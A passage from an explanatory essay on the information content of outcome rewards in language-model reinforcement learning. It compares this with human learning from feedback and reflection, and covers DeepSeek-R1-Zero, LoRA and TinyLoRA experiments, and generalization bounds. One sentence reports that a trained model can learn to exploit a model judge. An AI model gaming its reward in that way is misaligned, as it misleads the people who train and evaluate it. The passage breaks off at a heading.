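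They also trained an already capable model on the predictions alone, with no reward. Its pass rate rose by 3.8, 10.0 and 5.2 percentage points on three sets of tasks and fell by 3.9 on a fourth. Two of the three gains required discarding episodes with badly formed commands. So a model can sometimes improve without any reward by learning what its commands do.

Supervised fine-tuning usually ignores the same text. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) used example episodes in which terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. Training on those tokens too made little difference at first, but it changed the results of later reinforcement learning. A model with 4 billion weights then passed 7.2% of Terminal-Bench tasks on a single try, compared with 5.6% without that training. A larger model did slightly worse on a single try (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved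 more tasks when it had 16 tries (27.0% against 23.6%).

Not all of the 400 bits are worth learning. Terminal output and web pages contain product names, identification numbers and random strings, as *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) points out, and a model learns nothing about how to act by struggling to predict them. In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training on everything the agent reads gave unstable results on question answering and web shopping, sometimes worse than reinforcement learning alone. Their alternative scores each sentence or block of a page by how likely it makes the agent's actual next response, and trains only on the high-scoring text. This method gave better results more consistently, but it depends on the agent's judgement of what was relevant, which may be poor when the agent fails.

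An agent can also know what a command does without knowing which command caused a failure. In the thousand-choice example, an agent trained to predict terminal output could learn that deleting a file leads to errors, but the prediction signal itself wouldn't discourage the agent from deleting it.

### Graded rewards

A reward with more than two possible values can provide more than one bit per episode. A score for how many of ten tests passed has eleven possible values, so it can provide up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. It usually provides less, because tests tend to fail together. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory provide 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

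Partial credit helps most when success is rare. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses another language model to check which of five key parts of the correct solution appear in an attempt at a maths problem. A score from 0 to 5 can provide up to 2.6 bits, compared with 0.08 for a pass-or-fail reward at a pass rate of 1%. More importantly, two failed attempts can get different scores, so a group of attempts with no correct answer can still change the weights. The extra bits are useful only if the parts lead towards a solution and the checking model recognises them.

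Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRIDE* that scores remain a bottleneck even when every step gets one, because two quite different mistakes can receive the same score. Their argument is right about fixing mistakes but less so about locating them. In the thousand-choice example, marking every choice right or wrong would identify the decisive choice in a single episode, and if that choice had only two options, its mark would also show which was better. When a step could go wrong in many ways, a low score leaves the model to search for the fix, while a sentence of explanation can supply it.

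### Whether a bit is a bit

Ord's ratio counts a bit from text and a bit from a reward as equal, but Patel doubts that they are. Pretraining teaches a model what the internet looks like, which is only loosely related to doing useful work. Even a text that explains how to do a task rarely records how its author noticed and corrected mistakes, and it can't show a model how to use the model's own unusual mix of strengths. Reinforcement learning trains on the task directly. But Patel adds that these more useful bits are plentiful only when the pass rate is already reasonable.

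In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Millidge argues that the single bit from an episode is "all signal", while most of the bits in text are noise for the task. As evidence, he observes that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts works less well than a policy gradient, even though it provides a target for every token.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because the model wrote those attempts itself. Their tokens add only the fact that they succeeded, which the rewards also provide. The comparison therefore tests two ways of using the same few bits. The thousand-choice example also counts against the "all signal" claim, since 97% of each reward there was luck. Millidge acknowledges in a footnote that the signal can be very noisy.

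Millidge's point about relevance is sound, though. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) approaches the design of efficient learning agents by asking which information an agent should seek, how it should seek it and what it should keep. By that standard, a bit matters if it helps the agent choose better actions, so Millidge can accept Ord's arithmetic and still hold that a few bits are enough for large gains.

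## How do people learn from experience, and is the comparison fair?

The founder in Patel's example learns a great deal in ten years because her firm's success or failure is only a small part of the information she gets. Customers explain why they won't buy, a supplier lets her down, and a good engineer leaves and tells her why. Each of these events can correct a belief on the day it happens, whether or not the firm survives.

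It is less certain how far such wisdom carries over to the next firm. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein compared founders backed by venture capital, counting a firm as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before had about a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with about 20% for both first-time founders and those whose previous firm had failed. The successful founders' advantage may come from talent or reputation as much as from lessons learned. Going public is a crude measure of learning, but by that measure founders learned little from a failed venture.

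Karpathy's account of human learning covers more than reviewing good and bad steps. He told Patel that people gain knowledge from a book by producing their own thoughts in response to it or arguing about it with friends, not really by taking in its text. A model in pretraining only predicts the book's next token. Karpathy would like a stage in which the model thinks the material through and reconciles it with what it has already learned.

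He offered no experiments for this, but psychologists have run many relevant ones, mostly to find out which kinds of feedback help students and whether pausing to review improves later work.

### Marks and explanations

The nearest thing in a classroom to an outcome reward is a mark that shows only whether an answer was right. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 435 studies of feedback with about 61,000 learners. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit written d. An effect of 0.5 means that the average learner who got the feedback did better than about 69% of those who didn't. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes* (2015) did the same for 40 studies in which a computer responded to each answer. The average effects rise with the amount of information:

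| Feedback | Wisniewski and colleagues | *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 0.24 | not measured |
| Right or wrong only | not measured separately | 0.05 |
| The correct answer | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Explanation, or comments on how the learner worked | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The order agrees with the count of bits, with explanations at the top.

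There is some reason to doubt the 0.99. It rests on 42 effects and comes from comparing studies with different pupils and tasks. Across the whole collection, effects were larger in studies without a control group (0.63) than in studies with one (0.42). They were also larger in journal articles (0.49) than in dissertations (0.36), which suggests that some disappointing results never reached a journal. The researchers also sorted the feedback into types by reading the studies' abstracts, which often include little about what a teacher told the pupils.

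*Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes* (Mertens, Finn and Lindner, 2022) combines 77 experiments in a network meta-analysis. This method links experiments through the conditions they share, so it can rank two kinds of feedback even if few experiments compare them directly. Right-or-wrong feedback helped less than the other kinds, both for remembering material and for applying it to new problems. Explanations were the most likely to be the most effective kind.

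Individual experiments don't always find that explanations help more than right-or-wrong marks. Van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning*, randomly assigned students at a Dutch college to get explanations immediately, explanations after a delay, or only right-or-wrong marks after a delay. The three groups did not differ significantly on the final test. *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, which covers 116 uses of digital feedback, concludes that even right-or-wrong feedback is better than none.

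These students also had an easier job than a model in training. They usually got a mark for each question, so they knew which answer had earned it and could reconsider that answer. A coding agent gets one mark for an hour of work. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much a person would learn from a single score at the end of a long task.

Feedback can also make people perform worse. Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis of 607 effects, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases. The effects of feedback about failure and feedback about success did not differ on average. Wisniewski and colleagues, who looked only at education, found negative effects in 17% of cases. For motivation, 21% of effects were negative, and most of those came from rewards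 and punishments that contained little information.

A score affects a person's willingness to work as well as their knowledge. A language model's update rule has no obvious counterpart to a pupil losing motivation, so the effect sizes measured in people can't be applied directly to models. They do support the weaker claim that people use the explanations they get and learn more from them than from marks.

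### Reviewing an attempt afterwards

Armies have long practised something close to the review that Karpathy describes. In an after-action review, or debrief, participants compare what they expected with what happened, and work out what went well, what didn't and why. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples, many from medical training. Debriefs lasted 18 minutes on average and improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) found an improvement of 0.79 standard deviations across 61 studies.

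This is a large effect for 18 minutes of talk. But many of the studies that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined did not randomly assign people to debriefs, and the effect was about half as large when researchers measured performance objectively (0.58) as when somebody rated it (1.07).

Their definition of a debrief also requires a second source of information, such as a colleague, an observer or a video, so a person thinking alone doesn't count. Debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without (0.75 against 0.25), though only a few studies had no facilitator. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for American child-welfare agencies, reports that reviews work particularly well when participants have an objective record and don't rely on memory. Reviews of one person's work do better when an expert leads them, and an objective record then matters less.

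*Reflection as a strategy to enhance task performance after feedback* (Anseel, Lievens and Schollaert, 2009) separates the effect of reflection from the effect of feedback. In two studies with 640 and 488 people, participants worked on a simulated office job. Those who reflected on feedback improved more than those who only got feedback, and those who reflected without feedback did not improve. Reflection was less helpful for people who don't much enjoy thinking hard, because they engaged in it less.

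This is the most useful result for the comparison with models. It suggests that reflection helps people extract more from outside information but produces little by itself. Karpathy's maths student has the answer from the back of the book and every line of working, and a student with neither would have nothing to check the review against.

Reflection can still be a better use of time than another attempt. *Learning by Thinking* (Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues, 2014, revised 2023) reports ten experiments with 4,340 people. Most participants preferred more practice when they had the choice, which the paper argues is often a mistake. Reflection helped most early in learning, once people had enough experience to reflect on, and it could also help with related tasks. In one workplace experiment, according to Dawn's *Keeping a diary can improve your skills* (2014), trainees who spent the last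 15 minutes of each day writing about what they had learned scored 23% higher on the final test.

One of the four researchers, Francesca Gino, lost her tenure at Harvard in May 2025 after allegations of research misconduct, as reported in GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties with star* (2025). Gino denies wrongdoing, and Harvard's decision is not a finding against this paper, but it is a reason to put more weight on the results of Anseel's group.

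Karpathy's remark about books also has support. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 69 comparisons in which some learners had to explain the material to themselves, such as why one step of a worked example follows from the last. These learners did better than the others by about 0.55 standard deviations. But the material they explained was correct, so they too were learning from good information that came from outside.

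### Reward signals in the brain

Karpathy also claims that people use reinforcement for throwing a ball but hardly at all for thinking. This claim concerns what brains do with a bare reward, and brains do have a signal for reward. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague described recordings from dopamine cells in monkeys given drops of juice. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, the cells' firing dropped when the juice was due.

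The cells therefore seemed to signal a reward prediction error, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. In simplified form:

error = reward now + reward still expected − reward expected a moment ago

This resembles the advantage in a policy gradient, except that GRPO computes the advantage once, at the end of the episode, while the dopamine signal changes whenever the animal's expectations do.

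Suppose the founder starts with a 20% chance of success. She signs a large customer and the chance rises to 35%. The customer leaves, the chance falls to 10%, and eventually the firm fails. A policy gradient with a baseline of 0.20 would give −0.20 to every decision in the ten years, including those that won the customer. The rule above gives +0.15 when she signs the customer, −0.25 when the customer leaves and −0.10 when the firm fails. The three errors also add up to −0.20, but each arrives close to the events that caused it.

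This precision comes from the estimates of 20%, 35% and 10%, which the founder must have learned somewhere. A model can get such estimates from a learned value function. Experiments with juice also don't test whether dopamine cells track a company's prospects over several years.

Brains have a second way to narrow down the credit, because a reward affects only connections that were recently active. *A Critical Time Window for Dopamine Actions on the Structural Plasticity of Dendritic Spines* (Yagishita et al., 2014) studied this in slices of mouse brain by stimulating individual connections between cells and releasing dopamine at different delays. The connections grew if the dopamine came about 0.3 to 2 seconds after the stimulation, but not if it came much later. Theorists call this kind of fading mark of recent activity an eligibility trace. A basic policy gradient has no such fading.

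Two seconds is long enough to see whether a ball went through the hoop, which fits Karpathy's view that reinforcement is for motor skills. It is far too short to see how a business decision turns out, so people need some other way to link a late reward to its causes.

Replay might be one such route. Foster and Wilson (2006), in *Reverse replay of behavioural sequences in hippocampal place cells during the awake state*, recorded cells in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory, as rats ran along a track. These cells fire when the rat is in particular places. When the rats stopped at the end, the same cells fired again in reverse order, within a fraction of a second. Replaying a whole run that quickly could bring its first steps close enough in time to the reward for the brain to connect them. A policy gradient also goes back over the whole episode after the result, but it doesn't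 single out any part. Nobody has shown that rats use replay to judge which turns were mistakes.

In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, Daw and colleagues (2011) tested people on a task that needed no motor skill. Each participant chose between two options. One usually led to screen A and occasionally to screen B, and the other did the reverse. The participant then made another choice on whichever screen appeared, and either won money or didn't.

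Two kinds of learner respond differently when an option leads by its rare route to a screen that pays. A learner who repeats whatever was rewarded picks the same option next time, while one who understands the layout switches, because the other option usually leads to that screen. The participants' choices showed a mixture of the two. On this evidence, Karpathy is wrong that people reserve reinforcement for physical skills, and Mowshowitz is right that they use it in intellectual tasks too, but they combine it with a model of how the task works. A language model uses whatever understanding it has while attempting a task, but the basic policy gradient ignores that understanding when assigning credit.

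### How reflection goes wrong

A person who reviews an attempt usually knows how it ended, and this distorts the review. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to students, including all the facts available when each decision was made. The students rated the same decision as better thought out if it had ended well. Those who were asked said the outcome shouldn't count, but it still affected their ratings.

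Outcome bias closely resembles the fault Karpathy finds in reinforcement learning. A policy gradient corrects it by averaging over many attempts, which someone reviewing a single attempt can't do.

Knowing the result also changes what people think they could have foreseen. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, had people read about historical events with several possible endings. Those who were told which ending had occurred judged it more likely than those who weren't, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. A founder whose firm has just failed may remember warning signs that nobody would have noticed at the time, and resolve to watch for them.

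Single cases are weak evidence. Suppose a founder chooses between two strategies, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with a 20% chance, and thinks she is equally likely to have picked either one. If her firm fails, the chance that she picked the better strategy falls only from 50% to about 47%. Dropping the strategy because "it didn't work" would be a large change based on almost no evidence.

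The averaging rule would need about 340 attempts to detect a difference of this size. No founder has 340 companies, so she has to rely on causes she can see, such as customers who said the price was too high. Reading those causes correctly saves her hundreds of attempts, but if she misreads them, she carries the error into her next firm with more confidence than before. Unlike the noise in a policy gradient, the bias from a mistaken explanation doesn't average out.

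Reflection can be repetitive or unhelpful. In a conference study, *Reflection Is Not All It Is Cracked up to be* (Factor and Goffin, 2018), people received negative feedback on their work, and those randomly assigned to reflect on it felt worse than the others and found the feedback less clear. Karpathy told Patel that adults come to revisit the same thoughts and learn more slowly, while children still say surprising things. He thinks language models have this problem more severely, because ten reflections by a model on the same chapter come out nearly identical. He suggests that people keep looking for new input, such as conversation with others.

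### Who should be compared with whom?

An adult who learns from one mistake has spent decades learning what mistakes look like. The fair comparison is therefore with a pretrained model, because an untrained network would have to learn from rewards even that words form sentences.

Karpathy acknowledges this objection. He is reluctant to draw lessons from animals because evolution built so much into them. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, without having learned to through reinforcement. He calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", the practical substitute for that inheritance. Patel replies that the analogy is loose. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so he argues that evolution must have supplied mainly a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy agrees there is a difference, but thinks pretraining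 supplies both, since models also pick up from text the ability to learn from the context they are given.

A pretrained model has seen far more text than any person. Patel put the training text of Meta's Llama 3 at about 15 trillion tokens. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for thirty years would have met some 330 million words, about 30,000 times less. This count leaves out everything the person saw, touched, and learned by trying things, and those may be the experiences that teach people to judge their own work. But the comparison does show that the model's difficulties don't come from having read too little.

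A pretrained model can already do some of what Karpathy admires in people. While working on a problem, it may flag a mistake in its own work and go back, and Patel finds models most intelligent when they do this. This learning happens in the model's context, the text it is currently processing. Karpathy compares the context to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago.

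Patel compares how much the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 stores per token in its weights and in its context. The weights have about 0.07 bits of storage for each token of training text, if that storage is spread evenly. The model stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than learning, and most of those kilobytes may be redundant, but they make it less surprising that a model can use an error message well during an episode and retain so little of it afterwards.

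The founder still has her conclusions the next morning, including the wrong ones, but a model loses its context when the episode ends. Even if the model's last paragraph correctly explained its mistake, the basic training method keeps only the effect of the final reward, which makes the tokens it wrote more or less likely. To imitate how people learn, it is therefore easier to get a model to review its attempts than to make the review last.

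Poor memory may even help people learn. Karpathy told Patel that a model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person could do. He thinks forgetting the particulars forces people to look for general patterns, and that models would learn better with less memorized knowledge. If he is right, a model that stored every review word for word would still not have learned the founder's lesson about pricing, which she remembers long after forgetting the customer's name.

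## How can so little information produce large gains?

The clearest public example of a large gain from outcome rewards is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and gave it no example solutions to imitate. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and, equally, for putting the working and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek did not use another model to judge the reasoning, because it had found that the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge.

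Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million episodes. Over the run, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the model's most common answer from 16 attempts, well above the average human competitor. Models are now tested on much harder mathematics, but DeepSeek published enough detail about this run to count the information in it.

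At one bit per attempt, the correctness rewards provided at most 5.3 million bits, or 0.67 megabytes, about the size of a 110,000-word novel in plain text. The format reward adds little, because it provides no information once the model always gets the format right. The model has 671 billion weights, so the rewards supplied at most one bit per 126,000 weights. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, pretraining gets as much information from 1.8 million tokens of text, and Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

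Much smaller runs work too. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten pretrained models on sets of about 8,000 maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and from 27.6 to 49.6 for a Mistral model with 24 billion. Training failed when the problems were too hard for the model, as expected from the entropy ceiling. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies this kind of training to a much larger model, with a trillion weights.

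So little information can produce large gains partly because a small change of habit can have large effects. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, as it checked its work and tried alternatives more often. Its score jumped about 8,200 steps into the run, when DeepSeek raised the limit on an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. In Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model, the share of answers that checked a result or went back to try something else rose from almost nothing to about half. Checking an answer before giving it is close to a single yes-or-no choice, but it applies to every problem the model attempts and makes the model spend more computation on each.

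That explanation is incomplete. Suk and Duan wrote in October 2025 that researchers did not fully understand why this training works so well. The best evidence since then comes from experiments that limit how much a model can change.

### Training a small add-on

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights fixed. A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains nearly 17 million numbers, and ordinary training can change each of them separately. LoRA adds a correction to the whole matrix:

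W′ = W + γ × B × A

W is the original weight matrix, which stays fixed, and γ sets the size of the correction. At rank 1, the smallest version, B is a single column and A is a single row, each with 4,096 numbers. Multiplying every number in B by every number in A gives about 17 million corrections, but training adjusts only the 8,192 numbers in A and B. Higher ranks add more column-row pairs.

Thinking Machines tested Schulman's idea that such an add-on can hold everything a model learns from the rewards. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on two sets of maths problems, using both full training, in which all the weights can change, and LoRA at various ranks. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak performance as full training, within the noise in the results. They chose Llama because the Qwen models were pretrained on material that improves their maths, which makes it harder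 to see what reinforcement learning contributes. They got the same result with a Qwen model trained on a larger and harder set of problems. Under both training methods, that model learned to check its work and backtrack.

To match full training, LoRA has to cover all of the model's layers, and its best learning rate was about ten times the best rate for full training.

One of these runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits. Earlier research had found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, so the rank-1 add-on, with its 3 million trainable numbers, would have had room for nearly 19 times as much information as the rewards could supply. Supervised fine-tuning fills an add-on much faster, since text typically contains about 1 bit per token. When Thinking Machines used this method, the low-rank add-ons fell behind after a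 certain amount of training, apparently because they had run out of room.

Schulman also gives a short argument for why the limit of about one bit per episode does not depend on the size of the model. The update after an episode is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction is the change to the weights that would make the episode's tokens more likely, and the training program can work it out from the model and its own text. It therefore contains nothing new about what the trainers want. Only the advantage does, so:

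information in the update about the task ≤ entropy of the advantage

If the reward is pass or fail, an update can change a trillion weights and still contain at most one bit of information about the task. Schulman adds that this limit may apply only to policy gradients, and that a method that also learns to predict its environment could get more information from each episode.

LoRA also works on small models. *Tina* describes a family of reasoning models, built from a model with 1.5 billion weights, that gained more than 20% in reasoning performance with a tiny fraction of the usual computation. But even the smallest add-on in the Thinking Machines experiments had more capacity than necessary, so these results don't show how small a useful change can be.

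### Thirteen numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, fixes the possible shapes of the correction before training. It finds the few directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly, then combines them according to fixed random patterns. Training sets only the strength of each pattern, and all the layers can share the same strengths. Thirteen trained numbers can alter weights throughout the model, though only in thirteen fixed ways.

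The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using either GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, or supervised fine-tuning on worked answers. With an add-on of 13 trainable numbers, the model scored 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised fine-tuning. With 120 numbers, it scored 95% and 84%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with add-ons of at least a million numbers.

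The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training went through about 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, so the rewards from these 90,000 attempts provided at most 90,000 bits. The finished add-on therefore holds at most about 1/430 as many bits as the rewards could have provided. All those attempts may still have been needed, because most of each reward reflects luck, as in the example of the thousand choices, and it can take many thousands of rewards to find the right 208 bits.

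The size of the gain is less certain than the final score. Morris and colleagues write that the model started at 76%, which would make the gain 15 points. But in their results table, 76.0% is the starting score of a smaller model with 3 billion weights. The 7-billion-weight model starts at 88.2% and reaches 91.8% with 13 numbers, a gain of 3.6 points.

Morris and colleagues credit Zeng and colleagues with the 88.2% and with a score of 91.7% after training all the weights. In Zeng and colleagues' table, both figures are for the pretrained Qwen model. Morris and colleagues label their model "Instruct", which means it had already been trained further to follow instructions. The runs in Zeng and colleagues' table also used a harder set of problems and a different prompt. So the 88.2% doesn't show where the Instruct model started. The 76% may be right for the GSM8K runs, but Morris and colleagues'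 paper doesn't settle it.

This also affects the harder tests. Morris and colleagues report that training 196 parameters recovered 87% of the gain from full training, averaged over six benchmarks. If the small runs began with the Instruct model while the comparison figures came from the plain model, some of that 87% may come from the earlier instruction training.

The comparison between the two training methods is more reliable, because 91% and 83% are final scores at the same add-on size. If the true starting score was near 88%, reinforcement learning at that size improved the model, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse.

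Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar math problems in pretraining. The experiments cover only mathematics.

### Signal and noise

Beren Millidge and Morris and colleagues offer much the same explanation. A worked answer contains the method, but also one writer's choice of words, order and layout. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict all of it, because nothing in the answer marks which tokens matter. If a worked answer has 100 tokens at about 1 bit each, 7,500 answers contain about 750,000 bits, and an add-on with room for 208 bits can store very little of that.

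With rewards, the pushes on a habit that doesn't affect the result cancel out over many attempts, so the habit takes up no lasting room in the add-on. A useful habit gets a consistent push. Morris and colleagues therefore expect reinforcement learning to need much less room than imitation for the same improvement, and their experiments fit this prediction.

Millidge explains the gains by comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining. Next-token prediction is a mixture of countless small tasks, and the corrections for any one of them get lost among the rest. Reinforcement learning directs every update at one kind of task, so the model can improve at it quickly while staying about the same or getting slightly worse at everything else. According to Millidge, strong gains can appear in as few as ten steps. R1-Zero's reward, for example, took no account of readability, and its reasoning was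 hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

Morris and colleagues can't confirm Millidge's evidence that self-imitation does worse than a policy gradient, because their supervised runs used answers from the data set. They note that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

The mathematics gives another reason to doubt that this evidence supports the explanation. If the baseline in the earlier update rule is zero and rewards are 0 or 1, failed attempts contribute nothing and successful ones make each of their tokens more likely, just as imitating successful attempts does. If the attempts are fresh and the model trains on each once, the two updates are identical apart from their overall size. Adding a baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient update, so its direction stays the same. Training a model to imitate its own successes therefore can't fill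 it with irrelevant detail in a way that a policy gradient avoids.

Self-imitation and reinforcement learning with a baseline differ in how much random error their updates contain. For a step that has no effect on the result, leaving out the baseline multiplies the variance of the update by 1/(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 25%, this adds a third. At 90%, it makes the variance ten times as large, because nearly every attempt succeeds and the model mostly copies what it already does. Trainers may also reuse saved successes after the model has changed, which makes the two methods differ further. These differences may be enough to explain why self-imitation does worse, and they have more to do with the use of failed attempts and fresh data than with the number of bits.

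The explanation is stronger when a model imitates people's answers, because those tokens contain much that the model would not have written itself.

### A guarantee for new problems

A small add-on also makes it possible to prove something about new problems. A model that does well on its training problems may have memorised them. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculate a minimum accuracy for new problems from the same source. Their main formula, for rewards of 0 or 1, is:

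guaranteed accuracy = training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

- m is the number of training problems.
- n is the number of attempts at each problem used to measure the accuracy.
- C is the size of the compressed add-on in bits.
- δ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong, which the researchers set at 5%.

There are few short add-ons, so it is very unlikely that any of them would do well on hundreds of thousands of training problems but badly on others of the same kind. A long add-on could do this by containing the training answers.

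In mathematics, the compressed add-on took up 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training problems, or 59 per bit. With 64 attempts per problem, the formula subtracts about 9 percentage points, plus another 2 because accuracy was measured on a sample of 4,096 problems. For an add-on of 4 million bits, it would subtract more than 100 points, making the guarantee worthless. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), by Bridgewater AIA Labs, the investment firm's AI laboratory and the work's sponsor, puts the size limit at a few kilobytes, more than 500 times smaller than the smallest ordinary LoRA add-on for the model.

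Zhu and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Their add-ons took up about 3,400 to 8,000 bits. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy, and 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy with the add-on. Improvements outside school maths can therefore also fit into a kilobyte, and memorisation alone can't explain the improvements found here.

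The guarantee covers only problems from the same source as the training problems. For other subjects, the researchers needed a fresh set of marked problems. Training on mathematics helped in all three other subjects, but the model trained on database queries got worse at mathematics. Models in commercial use have far more than 4 billion weights, and nobody has shown that their training compresses equally well.

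The researchers' method for training such small add-ons complicates the signal-to-noise explanation. They first trained a teacher with a larger LoRA add-on, using outcome rewards. A student with 3,984 trainable numbers then wrote its own attempts and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. This method, on-policy distillation, earned rewards about 10% higher than training the same small add-on directly on outcomes for the same number of steps. Without distillation, the guarantees were 15% lower on average.

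Feedback on every token seems to help when the target is good, since distillation should have done worse if such feedback always obscured the useful signal. The teacher's probabilities reflect what works on these tasks, and they apply to text that the student wrote itself. A worked answer from another source has neither advantage. But the teacher learned what works from 102,400 of its own attempts, so the knowledge of the task still came from outcome rewards, and distillation made that knowledge easier for a small add-on to learn.

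The four runs compare as follows:

| Training run | Attempts, and most bits from pass-or-fail rewards | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 671 billion |
| Thinking Machines, rank-1 LoRA | 320,000 | 3 million |
| Morris and colleagues, 13 numbers | 90,000 | 13 (208 bits) |
| Zhu and colleagues, mathematics | 102,400 (for the teacher) | 3,984 in the student (7,726 bits compressed) |

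### Where the ceiling still applies

None of these experiments got more than one bit from a pass-or-fail reward. They show that some valuable changes need few bits, given what the model already contains. The 26 bytes in Morris and colleagues' experiment are useless without the 7 billion weights they adjust. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge for school maths and only its style of answering had to change. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, similarly conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Whether reinforcement learning can also teach new abilities is a separate dispute.

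The ceiling matters much more when a task requires knowledge that the model lacks and can't work out. Suppose a task depends on a ten-digit phone number that the model has never seen. A single line of text supplies all 33 bits, but a model that could only guess and learn whether it was right would need about five billion guesses on average, however focused it was on the task.

A model that never succeeds at a task also learns nothing from its rewards. Millidge agrees with Patel about this and thinks it is why older reinforcement learning was so slow. A program learning an Atari game from scratch had to work out everything from the score, including what the objects on the screen were, which could take millions of hours of play. A person already knows most of that and needs only a few corrections.

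Developers therefore often add a stage that Millidge calls mid-training. Before reinforcement learning starts, the model learns to predict text that resembles the tasks ahead, such as records of agents using tools, which ordinary web pages rarely contain. This raises the pass rate enough for rewards to provide information, and reduces the number of bits they have to supply.

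## Does outcome reward teach new abilities or bring out old ones?

In most published tests, outcome reward mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. It can also teach a model to solve problems it could not solve at all before, if the training set includes easier problems that lead up to them.

Patel concluded that RLVR naturally draws out abilities the pretrained model already has, because a model that never succeeds at a task learns nothing from its rewards. He named one exception, Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which was a new strategy. AlphaGo practised against itself, which kept its pass rate near 50%.

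Patel's premise is right, but he also assumes that if a task's pass rate is hopelessly low at the start of training, it will stay that low. Practice on other tasks might raise it.

### When a model never succeeds

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tests the premise directly. The researchers rewarded models only for writing one particular film quotation word for word, and measured how often they did so before and after training:

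| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

After the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to raise Qwen3-8B's rate to 43%, training with the same reward raised it to 100%, so the reward was not the problem in the first row.

No single pass rate marks the point where learning becomes possible. In another test, a model that solved one AIME problem in 3.9% of attempts reached only 10.2% with outcome rewards, but 92.2% with partial credit for reaching key parts of the solution. However, the researchers had to know the solution to award partial credit, and they tried it on only one problem.

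### A thousand tries without training

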